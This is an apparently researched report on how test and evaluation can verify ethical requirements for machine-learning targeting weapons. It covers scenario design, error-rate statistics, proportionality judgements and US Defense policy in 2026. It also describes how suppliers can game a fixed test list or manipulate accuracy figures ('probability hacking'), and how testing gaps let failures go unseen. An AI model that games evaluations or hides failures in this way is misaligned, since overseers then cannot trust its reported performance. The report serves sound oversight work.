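# Verifying ethical requirements for machine-learning-enabled weapons through test and evaluation

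## What ethical requirements are and how weapons are tested

A machine-learning-enabled weapon (ML-enabled weapon) is a weapon in which a model learned from data performs a function that affects the use of force, such as recognising targets. Armed forces place ethical requirements on these weapons, which are conditions on their behaviour, development or use that come from the law of war, ethical principles that a military has adopted, or military values. For example, a weapon may be required to tell a civilian truck from a tank, or to shut down when its operator orders it to. Test and evaluation means running a weapon under controlled conditions and judging from the results whether it does what it should. Engineers developed it to check requirements such as range and accuracy in aircraft, missiles and armour. It is much less settled how far testing can show that a weapon meets an ethical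 requirement.

Most published guidance on the subject is American. The US Defense Department has also been called the Department of War since President Trump ordered the change in 2025, though only Congress can make it formal, as Vincent (2026) notes in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. The department's central AI office, formerly the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), became the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026. By February 2026, the department had reported 378 uses of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The uses GAO examined included automatic target recognition.

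### What a learned model is

A small attack drone with a camera and a warhead might need software that picks out armoured vehicles on the ground. An engineer could write the recognition rules by hand, such as reporting an armoured vehicle if the object is between six and ten metres long, has tracks, carries a long barrel and gives off engine heat. Anyone can read such rules and work out in advance whether the drone will mistake a tracked excavator for an armoured vehicle. But the rules often fail, because a tank under a camouflage net shows neither tracks nor barrel, and nobody can write down every way a tank can look from the air.

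A learned model replaces the rules with numbers that a computer fits to examples. Engineers collect thousands of aerial images, and people label each one as showing an armoured vehicle or something else. The model is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns the pixel values of an image into a score between 0 and 1. The parameters start out random, so the scores are worthless at first. A training program compares each score with the label, works out which way to move each parameter to shrink the error, and shifts them all slightly in that direction. After many such steps, tanks score near 1 and tractors near 0, at least on the training images. The engineers then choose a threshold, say 0.8, above which the drone reports a target. A lower threshold catches more tanks under nets but also flags more farm machinery.

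The finished software contains no written definition of an armoured vehicle, so a tester has to infer from the model's behaviour how it recognises one. The model may respond to the shape of a turret or to the churned mud that happened to surround most of the tanks in the training images, and either rule would give the same scores on those images.

New surroundings make this worse. A National Academies committee that studied testing in the US Air Force wrote in *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) that fielded models are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data and to behave in unanticipated ways. In the committee's example, a model mislabels an object absent from its training images, and the committee warned that this mistake could feed into a targeting decision. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on new images, but retraining changes its parameters,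 so test results from the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

### Where the requirements come from

The law of war supplies the firmest requirements. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, sets out the main ones, and the United States, which never ratified it, accepts their core as customary law. Distinction means that attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Precautions are the practical steps that attackers owe civilians: doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means that reduce incidental harm, warning civilians where circumstances permit, and calling off an attack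 once it becomes clear that the target is not a lawful one. (Article 36 of the same treaty obliges its parties to review the legality of new weapons.)

The drone's model recognises armoured vehicles, but that is not enough to apply these rules, because whether the law protects people and things depends on their status and conduct. An armoured ambulance and a tank whose crew has climbed out to surrender are both armoured vehicles, yet the law protects the ambulance and forbids attacking the crew. Proportionality is even harder to judge from the image, because it depends on how much the attack would contribute to an operation that the drone's camera does not show.

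The rules also place legal duties on people, not on drones. A Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use. If this conventional view is right, a test can never show that a weapon "complies with distinction", only that it behaves predictably enough for a commander to comply while using it. Someone still has to define "predictably enough" in numbers.

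Rules of engagement are a second source of ethical requirements. These are a commander's orders on when, where and against whom troops may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. They also change from one operation to the next. For example, they might permit attacks on any armoured vehicle east of a river one week and forbid all attacks within 500 metres of a hospital the next. A weapon may therefore pass its tests under one set of rules and be used under another.

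Some ethical requirements rest on values that no law imposes. An army may decide to let a column of retreating conscripts go even when it could lawfully attack them. Some people object to letting a machine decide to kill at all, however accurate it is. "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm," Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said in a statement to NOTUS.

People in Washington disagree about how much weight such values should carry. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memorandum that ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services (Department of War, 2026). Defense One (2026), in *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy*, took this to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard for force in general, with no higher standard for autonomy. The AI company Anthropic refused contract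 changes that removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it, as Liang (2026) recounts in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The outcome matters to testers because a value above the legal minimum is tested only if someone with authority writes it into the weapon's requirements.

### The five AI ethical principles

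The Defense Department has one official list of ethical commitments for AI. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, spent 15 months drafting it and consulted AI experts, current and former department leaders and the public, according to the U.S. Army's *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics*. The department adopted the result on 24 February 2020, for combat and non-combat uses alike. Its own summary, the Department of Defense's *A Closer Look*, and the fuller text in AQMEN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) give the following commitments:

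1. Responsible. Personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
2. Equitable. The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias in its AI.
3. Traceable. The people who work with an AI capability understand the technology well enough, and its methods, data sources and design documents are open to audit.
4. Reliable. Each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses over its whole life.
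5. Governable. Engineers design AI to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to allow the disengagement or deactivation of a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

The wording on "equitable" changed between the board's draft and the text the department adopted. In the American National Standards Institute's summary of the board's proposals (ANSI, 2019), "equitable" concerned bias that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons", in combat systems as well as others. That idea is fairly concrete for a weapon. For example, a model has a lethal bias if it misidentifies men in one region's traditional dress as fighters more often than men in another's. The adopted version refers only to unintended bias, which leaves testers to decide which biases matter.

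The principles are still in force on paper in late 2026. The GAO report of October 2026 traces them from the 2020 memorandum through a reaffirmation in May 2021, and describes Responsible AI, the department's programme for trustworthy AI, as the approach that implements them. Hegseth's January strategy memorandum neither mentions nor revokes the principles. In it, he redefines "Responsible AI" as AI without ideological "tuning" and without usage limits that might restrict lawful military applications, and tells the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. That instruction is broad enough that it could affect the principles too. The news site techdatorom (2026) quotes him as saying in a speech that month, "Gone are the days of equitable AI", which is hard to reconcile with the second principle. The department has also filed its 2020 announcement, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles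 of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, in a "historical collection" with a warning about outdated information, though this looks more like archiving than repeal.

The principles had limited practical force even before 2026. On an older web page, *Responsible AI*, the CDAO promises that the department neither develops nor deploys AI that conflicts with the principles. GAO auditors asked officials on ten AI projects about this kind of promise, and NPR (2026) reported the answers in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Four of the ten said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets, six working guidelines that the department derived from the principles in 2021. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early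 stage. Still, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the document behind the tenets is a memo and "not a department instruction". The principles also rest on a memorandum.

### Sorting requirements by what they constrain

Knowing where a requirement came from does not tell a tester how to check it. What it constrains is a better guide.

Output requirements constrain what the weapon itself does. The drone must not report civilian trucks as armoured vehicles, must not attack outside the area its operator has set, and must break off within a stated time of receiving the order to stop. Testers can check these requirements by running the weapon and recording what it does, provided they know what it should have done in each case.

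Human-machine requirements constrain the people and the weapon together. Suppose the drone's screen shows "armoured vehicle, 0.94" and gives the operator eight seconds to approve the strike. Even if the model is right every time, the operator may be pressing a button without exercising any judgement. Only tests with real operators under realistic time pressure can reveal this. Proportionality is also a human-machine requirement, because a person has to estimate the military advantage. Setting a pass mark for these requirements is difficult. Liang points out that "appropriate levels of human judgment", the key phrase in the US policy on autonomous weapons (Directive 3000.09), has lacked a clear definition.

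Process requirements constrain how people build and maintain the weapon. They cover where the training images came from, who labelled them, what the engineers did to look for bias, and whether an outsider could audit the work. Evidence of this has to come from records and interviews, because flight tests can't reveal it.

A single term in a policy can contain several kinds of requirement. "Governable" includes an output requirement (the drone stops when told to) and a human-machine requirement (the operator notices in time that it needs stopping). "Equitable", as adopted, is a process requirement because it obliges the department to take steps, though the worry behind it is about outputs. The annual defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 also mixes kinds of requirement. In Liang's account, it would require human supervision, a means of termination, a fail-safe return to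 manual control, monitoring data for controllers, stored records of how the system selected its targets, and compliance with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. The means of termination could already be tested on a range, but compliance with the law of armed conflict can't be tested until somebody breaks it down into smaller requirements of known kinds.

### Verification, validation and the main kinds of testing

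Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. Suppose a drone must report no more than one civilian truck in a thousand as an armoured vehicle. Testers can run images of civilian trucks through the model and count the mistakes. If the true error rate were one in a thousand or higher, the model would get through 3,000 independent images without a mistake less than 5 per cent of the time (0.999 to the power of 3,000 is just under 0.05). About 3,000 images without a mistake would therefore support the claim that the drone meets the requirement at the customary 95 per cent confidence level, provided the images match the mix of trucks, weather and terrain that the drone will meet in use.

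Validation means checking whether the requirement fits the real need. For example, if the refugees in an area travel by tractor and bus, the drone can pass its truck test and still seriously endanger them. Validation is often harder than verification for ethical requirements, because the real need is a legal or moral judgement and the written requirement is someone's attempt to quantify it.

The programme office, the team that manages a weapon's purchase, writes the test and evaluation master plan, which ties the weapon's requirements to its tests. According to the National Academies committee, the plan contains thresholds (the minimum acceptable results), objectives (the desired results), the criteria for evaluation, and the points at which officials will decide whether the programme goes ahead. An ethical requirement has little chance of affecting any of those decisions unless the plan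 gives it a measure and a threshold.

Developmental testing runs throughout design and development. The contractor, the programme office and government test centres test components, then subsystems, then the whole weapon, to find defects and check technical performance against the specification and the contract. For the drone, this would include measuring the model's error rates on stored images and flying it over parked vehicles on a range. Engineers use the results to decide what to fix, and managers use them to decide whether the design is ready for the next stage.

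In operational testing, typical users operate the weapon in conditions as close as possible to combat. Testers assess its effectiveness (whether a unit can carry out its mission with the weapon) and its suitability (whether ordinary troops can run and maintain it). The test organisation is independent of the programme office, so that the people who want the weapon approved do not evaluate it. For major programmes, the results inform the decision to begin full-rate production and field the weapon. Most evidence on human-machine requirements has to come from this stage, because this is when soldiers use the complete system.

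Live-fire testing measures how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is to its targets. Testers fire real munitions at the system or its parts, and fire the system's own munitions at realistic targets. US law has long required such tests for major programmes before full-rate production. The tests bear on ethics indirectly, because measurements of blast and fragments help planners estimate harm to bystanders, which they must do to judge proportionality. The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational and live-fire testing and advises the Secretary of Defense on both.

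The Air Force has traditionally treated developmental and operational testing as separate phases. An aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to the designers, and one that later fails operational testing goes back to development. The National Academies committee concluded that this approach worked well for most Air Force weapons for 70 years but fails for AI. A model needs continual retraining as conditions change, so its development never really ends. It also needs monitoring and new tests after fielding, which the old sequence did not provide for. In 2023 the committee found that the Air Force still had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI.

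DOT&E was in a similar position that year. Alexander (2023), then its chief AI officer, set out plans in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* to evaluate the "operational and ethical performance" of AI systems. She still listed new measures of ethical performance as a research priority, and she warned that the armed services might field AI-enabled systems before testers could define adequate testing. DOT&E issued guidance the following year in Manual 5000.101. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds. Hegseth's January strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding and sets up a monthly board that can waive any non-statutory requirement.

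## A scenario-based test plan for a target-recognition model, and where it fails

Testers usually check a weapon by running it in a chosen set of situations and generalising from the results to all the others it might meet. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes the same routine for autonomous systems in three steps: generate scenarios, simulate them, and analyse the results. The small attack drone, which uses a learned model to recognise armoured vehicles, illustrates how far this routine can verify ethical requirements.

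### An invented plan for the drone

The plan below is invented and shorter than a real one, but real testers do the same arithmetic. It checks whether a drone meets two requirements. The drone must report at least nine in ten of the tanks it sees, and it must report a civilian vehicle as armoured less than once in 1,000 sightings. The testers pick eight conditions that they expect to affect the result, called factors, and give each one three levels.

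| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in view | tank | civilian truck | tracked excavator |
| Range | 500 m | 1,500 m | 3,000 m |
| Camera angle below the horizon | 15° | 45° | 80° |
| Light | noon | dusk | moonlight |
| Weather | clear | rain | fog |
| Clutter | open field | scattered trees | village |
| Share of the object hidden | none | a quarter | half |
| Civilians within 100 m | none | 1 to 5 | more than 20 |

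Each trial tests one combination of levels. The testers might park an excavator at the edge of a village on a rainy evening, cover a quarter of it with branches, post three actors nearby, and fly the drone past at 1,500 metres with the camera at 45°. If the model's score passes the 0.8 threshold, the drone reports a target and the testers record a mistake.

Eight factors at three levels each make 3 to the power of 8, or 6,561, combinations. At ten flights a day, flying each combination once would take nearly two years and give only one right or wrong answer for each, so the testers fly a sample.

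### How testers cut the number of trials

One way to choose the sample is pairwise testing, in which every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. The method is based on how ordinary software fails. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, reports that studies between 1999 and 2004 found that one or two parameters cause most software failures, and that nearly all failures involve six or fewer. For instance, a program might crash only when the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2, and any test that combines those two conditions will expose the fault.

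The drone's eight three-level factors form 28 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, for a total of 252. Each trial covers 28 of these combinations, so the testers need at least nine trials. Thirteen are enough, compared with the 6,561 needed to test every combination of all eight factors. The research centre SBA Research catalogues tables of this size, known as covering arrays, in which each row is a trial and every combination of levels for each pair of factors appears at least once.

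Design of experiments is more ambitious because it lets testers predict results for combinations they never ran. They choose trials that let them fit an equation to the results. If all eight factors were plain numbers, a common choice would be an equation with 45 coefficients: a constant, eight for the factors, eight for their squares and 28 for their pairwise products. Factors that are not numbers, such as the object in view, need some extra terms, but a hundred or so well-chosen trials are often enough to estimate all the coefficients. The fitted equation then gives an expected result for any combination, with a margin of error.

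Inferring performance between test points works well for an ordinary weapon. If a missile lands on average three metres off at a range of 1,000 metres and five metres off at 2,000, engineers have good physical reasons to expect about four metres at 1,500, and would be very surprised by 40. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a roadmap from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research organisation that works for the Pentagon, gives the example of aircraft. Engineers understand aerodynamics so well that they can test an aircraft near the edges of its flight envelope and infer that it is safe everywhere inside.

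The method assumes that results change smoothly between test points and that the factors on the testers' list are the ones that cause the results. Porter and colleagues write that the doubt in a flight test is mostly about measurement, since nobody questions that airspeed and altitude affect how an aircraft flies. With software that makes decisions, testers can't be sure that the factors they varied are the ones it responds to.

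### Failures between the test points

A learned model can be brittle, meaning that a very small change in the input sharply changes the output. The drone's model might score a truck at 0.1 in rain and in thick fog, but at 0.9 in a thin mist that makes the truck's load look like a turret. An equation fitted to the rain and fog results would predict about 0.1 for the mist too.

Random trials are a poor way to find a small pocket of failures. If the model fails in 0.5 per cent of the conditions, each trial has a 99.5 per cent chance of missing them, and the chance that 200 trials all miss them is 0.995^200, or 37 per cent. The testers would need 598 trials to reduce that risk to 5 per cent.

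Pairwise trials will probably miss a failure that depends on five factors. If the model fails only in fog, at dusk, from a steep angle, in a village, with half the vehicle hidden, 13 trials can include at most 13 of the 243 ways to set those factors. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) notes this limit and combines covering arrays with other search techniques. Testers can also use a stronger array, which needs at least 243 trials to cover every five-way combination and at least 729 to cover every six-way combination. Those numbers are manageable in simulation, but the array still contains only the listed levels, which don't include the thin mist. NIST's finding about six factors may not apply to a neural network, because the network computes its score from every pixel, and there is little reason to expect its failures to depend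 on a handful of conditions that people have names for.

Testers can still use combinations to decide where to look. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) measures the proportion of valid combinations that appear in a data set. If the drone will encounter excavators in villages by moonlight but its training images include none, testers should start with that combination.

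The best-known military example is a test of an experimental target recogniser, reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described the test in December 2021. The program did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When the testers gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The 90 per cent in the headline was the confidence the program assigned to its answers, not a measured success rate, so an operator who relied on it would have had no warning of the errors.

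Simpson blamed the training data. His figures are spoken estimates, and his account can't show which change caused the failure, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. The move from an oblique to a near-vertical view is also a large change. The drone plan varies the camera angle from 15° to 80°, so it would probably have caught a failure caused by the angle. But it never puts more than one vehicle in view, so it would have missed a failure caused by crowding.

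### Too many trials for rare harms

A couple of hundred trials with tanks are enough to estimate a detection rate of about 90 per cent to within four percentage points or so. The limit on civilian vehicles needs far more, as the earlier calculation with truck images showed. For any error rate p, setting (1 − p) to the power of n equal to 5 per cent gives the number n of flawless trials that testers need for 95 per cent confidence:

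n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without an error, or ten months at ten flights a day. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 trials, or more than eight years. If the model makes one error, the 2,995 trials rise to about 4,700.

The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand frames from one video of one truck are closer to a single trial than to 3,000, because whatever causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next.

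Even a test without errors supports only a claim about the average error rate over the conditions tested. Suppose the drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for an armoured one once in 10,000 sightings in clear weather and once in 100 in fog. If 5 per cent of the trials are foggy, the average is about 0.6 in 1,000 and the drone meets the requirement. If it is then used in a valley where half the days are foggy, the average rises to about 5 in 1,000, five times the limit. The safest course would be to check the limit separately in each of the 4,374 combinations that have a civilian vehicle in view, but that would take about 13 million trials.

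Flying 13 million trials is impractical, and the European Defence Agency describes covering all possible scenarios as unfeasible for autonomous systems. Simulation can supply enough trials, but the simulated scenes have to match reality in every respect that affects the model. Porter and colleagues point out that this is circular, because testers can't validate the simulation without knowing which features of the world the system responds to, and they don't yet know this if the system is a black box.

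### Judgements without an agreed right answer

The correct result has been obvious in every trial so far because the testers parked the vehicle themselves. The source of the correct result is called a test oracle, which NIST describes as the expected output for each test. People can often act as the oracle if the task is narrow enough. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey says people still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like in such uses.

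Proportionality is much harder to test. If a tank stands 60 metres from a bus with 20 people on board, testers must judge whether the expected harm to them would be excessive in relation to the military advantage of destroying the tank. Ten experienced officers might split six to four, and there is no numerical threshold in law to settle the disagreement. If the drone holds fire, the testers therefore have no correct answer to score it against.

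Testers can replace the oracle, but that changes what the test measures. If they use a panel's majority view, a pass means that the drone agrees with that panel. They can test precisely against a fixed rule, such as no strike when more than five civilians are within 100 metres, but the rule will forbid some lawful strikes and allow some unlawful ones.

Another option is to score each action on several ethical attributes and combine the scores. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes a way to derive the weights automatically and tests it on a simulated autonomous weapon facing a formation of armoured vehicles. The choice of weights can change which action scores highest. In an invented example, attacking scores 0.9 for protecting friendly troops and 0.2 for protecting civilians, while holding fire scores 0.3 and 0.9. With equal weights,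 holding fire scores higher, by 0.60 to 0.55. With weights of 0.6 for troops and 0.4 for civilians, attacking scores higher, by 0.62 to 0.54. A formula makes the choice of weights consistent, but it doesn't give a commander who rejects those weights a reason to accept them.

*SEED-SET* (2026) presents a method for choosing informative ethical tests when each trial is expensive. It acknowledges that the method assumes users state their true preferences, because the evaluation depends on the user's own notion of good behaviour. The method also lets large language models stand in for human evaluators to save time. A good result therefore means that the system behaves as a particular user would like, which is useful if that user is the commander who will answer for the strike, but much less useful if commanders disagree. For groups of learning systems, *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent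 Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2021) warns that correct behaviour of the whole system may not even be definable, particularly once conditions change after deployment.

### Requirements that do not show in the output

A test of 200 trials may not show whether a drone crew is exercising any judgement. If the model makes a mistake once in 1,000 sightings, there is an 82 per cent chance that it makes none in 200 trials. A crew that studies each image before approving a strike would then have the same record as a crew flying the same drone on the same trials that presses "approve" every time.

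Testers can deal with part of this by planting false detections and counting how many each crew catches. But the crews know they are being tested, so the results may overstate how well they normally perform. Testers also need to run separate trials of the software. Porter and colleagues note that testers can't learn what the system does alone from a test in which a human intervenes, or assess the operator's ability to intervene from a test without a human.

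The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI platform for finding and handling targets. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on the work of Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, reports that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards, or one every 17 seconds. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final call, but Manson says the process has become so fast that their ability to cross-check is eroding. An accuracy test would not detect this change, because the system's accuracy could stay the same.

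Process requirements are even harder to check from the model's output, and examining the finished software helps only a little. Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories write in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023) that many of the decisions behind a model are difficult to derive from the deployed system alone. They propose that independent assessors inspect the training data, compare it with data from the place of use, review the source code and retrain the model themselves. These checks all depend on the developer handing over the material.

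### War outside the listed scenarios

Maven's more recent recognisers also failed in new places. The project began in 2017 to find objects in drone video, most of it from the Middle East. A review of Manson's book on the subject, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), puts the success rate of some models at 70 per cent in Afghanistan. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, the models could not recognise objects in snow or tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent and recovered only after the contractors retrained the models on new images.

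These figures come from interviews rather than published test reports, and it isn't clear whether "success" accounts for false alarms. But they come from real operations and are consistent with the Air Force case. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that automatic target recognition has not been successful on the autonomous drones she investigated, though she attributes this partly to late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone.

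After Ukraine, any tester would add snow to the list. It is harder to foresee a tank without its turret or a drop of sea spray on a drone boat's only lens, which Manson says can interfere with tracking. *SEED-SET* assumes that all scenarios are known and fixed before testing starts, and the drone plan implicitly assumes the same. Software can now generate hundreds of scenarios, such as the 215 simulated configurations in *REBAR* (2026), but only within ranges that someone has chosen.

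An enemy can also influence which conditions occur. If half-hidden tanks in fog make up 0.5 per cent of the test conditions and the drone can't detect them, the average score barely drops. Once the enemy notices, it will move tanks in fog and under cover whenever it can, and the failure will become common. In Ukraine, the Americans responded by having models retrained overnight, according to Manson. That restored performance but made the earlier test results less relevant.

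### Training to the test

If the contractor knows which scenarios are on a fixed list, its engineers can train the model on them until it passes, and the score is then poor evidence about how the model performs on anything else. The score can mislead even if nobody cheats. Suppose a contract requires 85 per cent accuracy on 200 test images, and a company's models are really 80 per cent accurate. Each model has about a 4 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the company builds 20 versions whose mistakes are independent and submits the one that scores best on those images, the chance that it passes is nearly 60 per cent.

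This kind of selective reporting is an old problem in statistics, known as p-hacking. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) extends the idea to military machine learning as "probability hacking", adjusting the performance metrics or the data behind them in ways that make the accuracy figure untrustworthy. Janssens and Middeldorp write about radars that detect small drones and illustrate the problem with two invented cases.

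In one scenario, a start-up wins a public tender because its model scored best in both urban and rural tests. The start-up doesn't mention that all its training data came from fixed-wing drones. Attackers then send a rotary-wing drone to a large public event, and the radar fails to detect it. In the other scenario, a military force buys a radar because it meets an agreed threshold of 85 per cent accuracy. The force asks how the manufacturer developed the model only after the purchase, and the manufacturer refuses to answer, citing trade secrets. The training data came entirely from clear, dry days, and an employee had manipulated the accuracy figure. During a hailstorm the radar triggers too early, the commander fires at the wrong moment with no time to reload, and the base is destroyed.

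Both cases are invented, so they show how probability hacking could happen but not how often it does. The start-up's failure looks more like ordinary unrepresentative data than hacking, since nobody tuned anything on purpose. Janssens and Middeldorp still count it as hacking because the published accuracy misled the buyer.

Their remedy is pre-registration, which would require suppliers to record the research design and each later update, including which data they chose and why, so that a buyer or a court could check the accuracy claim against the record. In the first case, the buyer would have seen that the data covered only fixed-wing drones. This rule seems sensible and easy to follow. They also argue that the level of accuracy matters less than whether the figure can be trusted, since a high threshold tempts suppliers to manipulate the figure. That is only partly right for a weapon, because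 a trustworthy figure of 60 per cent would still rule out most uses. Finally, they hold that a commander can't review the model's output in real time and so has to be able to trust it blindly, which is hard to reconcile with any requirement for human judgement over force.

### What scenario tests are good for

Scenario tests are still good at exposing hazards that someone has already thought of. A day of flights in snow would have revealed Maven's weakness before the war in Ukraine did, and a few images from directly overhead exposed one in the Air Force's program. A failed trial is also much stronger evidence than a passed one, because a single truck reported as a tank in fog proves that the drone can make that mistake, and 200 correct answers don't rule the mistake out.

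Scenarios also help people work out what the requirement should be, and Janssens and Middeldorp use them mainly for this. Their method starts with a gap in current capabilities that machine learning might fill, then adds a story about its use that covers the legal basis for force, the type of conflict, the surroundings, the threat and the weather. Lawyers, engineers and operators go through the story together to find requirements, which officials write into policies, standards and purchasing rules. The fixed-wing story, for example, leads to a requirement that suppliers disclose which types of aircraft their data cover.

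They also warn that a legal department that demands proof early in development that a model can distinguish civilian from military objects may stop useful work and gain only a false sense of compliance, because distinction depends on the context of use. The point about context is strong, but it is a reason to specify the context before testing. A developer who puts the question off for too long may find that the training data can no longer be used to answer it.

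Average performance is also useful if there is something to compare it with. The National Academies committee expected users to judge an AI-enabled system against the performance they had before AI, and held that users have as much say as testers in how much testing is enough. If tired analysts mistake five trucks in 1,000 for armoured vehicles, a drone that mistakes two may spare civilians even if the test limit is one. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's developers struggled to make this comparison, partly because they had no baseline for human accuracy.

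A contributor to Lawfare defends testing because it replaces the question of whether AI can be trustworthy with one that is easier to answer, whether a specific system performs in line with legal obligations in a specific context. This suggests narrowing the context until the tests cover it. Manson describes one version of this to Bateman. Some argue that in a war in the western Pacific, the military could treat everything within a marked box of sea as hostile once civilian ships have had time to leave, and that a model that can only detect an object might then be good enough. This makes the tests much easier to pass because it moves the hardest ethical judgement to whoever declares the box empty, but it would put a fishing boat with a broken radio in serious danger.

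### Modelling what drives the system's decisions

The IDA roadmap by Porter and colleagues offers the most developed answer to these problems. Porter and colleagues argue that testers can either run every case or generalise from some, and that generalising requires a model of what causes the results. For aircraft that model is aerodynamics, which holds from one aircraft to the next. Decision-making software has no comparable shared physics, so testers have to find out what information drives the choices of each system separately.

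The roadmap's example is a self-driving car. In many places the edge of the road coincides with a rise in the ground, such as a kerb or a bank. A car trained there may learn to find the edge by the rise and pass every test, but then drive off a cliff, where there is no rise. The car decides the same way in both places, but the testers were wrong about what it was responding to.

The drone could fail in the same way. If its model responds to churned mud instead of turrets, it will pass repeated trials on a range where tanks have torn up the ground, then report tractors in a muddy farmyard as tanks. More trials on that range would not reveal the error, because mud is not among the eight factors and always appears with the tanks.

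Porter and colleagues contrast a landmine with a robot sentry that shoots approaching enemies. People know that a pressure mine responds to weight, so they can infer without running a trial that it cannot tell a valid target from an invalid one. To make a similar inference about the sentry, they would need to know how it picks its targets.

Testers should therefore look for behaviour they failed to predict, good or bad. An unexpected success shows that they have misunderstood the system, just as an unexpected failure does. Predictable bad behaviour is often easier to manage. If the drone reliably misses tanks in fog, commanders can ground it when there is fog.

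The procedure has four parts: obtain a model of the system's decisions, verify it, validate it and accredit it.

The model is easiest to obtain when engineers wrote the rules. With a neural network, testers might blank out the turret in a set of images, then the mud, and see which change affects the score. Some systems are a mixture, with one network that finds edges, another that builds shapes from them and a third that names the object. Testers can feed artificial inputs to each part separately, then to increasingly long chains of parts.

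A quick review at this stage can save a lot of work. For example, if a car finds the edge of the road by its painted lines, reviewers can tell without a long trial that it will fail on gravel roads, which have no painted lines.

Testers verify and validate the model by using it to predict what the system will do in new conditions, then trying to prove the prediction wrong, first in simulation and later in live trials. When a prediction fails, they revise the model and start again. Accreditation is the decision that the model is good enough for its purpose. Once the model is accredited, testers can return to design of experiments, now with factors they have good reason to think affect the system.

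This is a convincing account of what testers can infer. The muddy range shows that no number of trials can make up for a wrong list of factors. It is less certain whether testers can carry out the approach. In 2020, Porter and colleagues described one technique for tracing which features matter inside a network as extremely labour-intensive, with mixed success, and the data-driven methods need large amounts of realistic input. A model of the system's decisions also rests on a finite number of trials, so it reduces uncertainty about untested cases but does not eliminate it. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) still lists unknown performance in untested scenarios as a consequence of black-box components.

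Contractors can also block the work. Porter and colleagues report that every programme they had encountered refused to tell testers how its system made decisions or let them instrument it, in order to protect the algorithms. They recommend that the department secure rights to the decision software and its data, but acknowledge that it has failed to do so before.

For systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate, the roadmap suggests copying how hospitals train junior doctors, who begin with low-risk tasks under supervision. The drone would start as a spotter that reports vehicles to a person and has no authority to attack. It would record which vehicles it would have attacked, and testers would compare that record with what the vehicles turned out to be. This would give testers evidence from real operations before the drone could kill anyone by mistake. But for strikes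 that depend on a judgment of proportionality, someone would still have to decide which would have been wrong.

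## The US directive on autonomous weapons and its 2026 revision

A failed test stops a weapon only if someone with the authority to reject the weapon must review the result. For autonomous weapons in the United States, that authority comes from Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed in November 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the original text on 25 January 2023 and makes testing a condition of approval.

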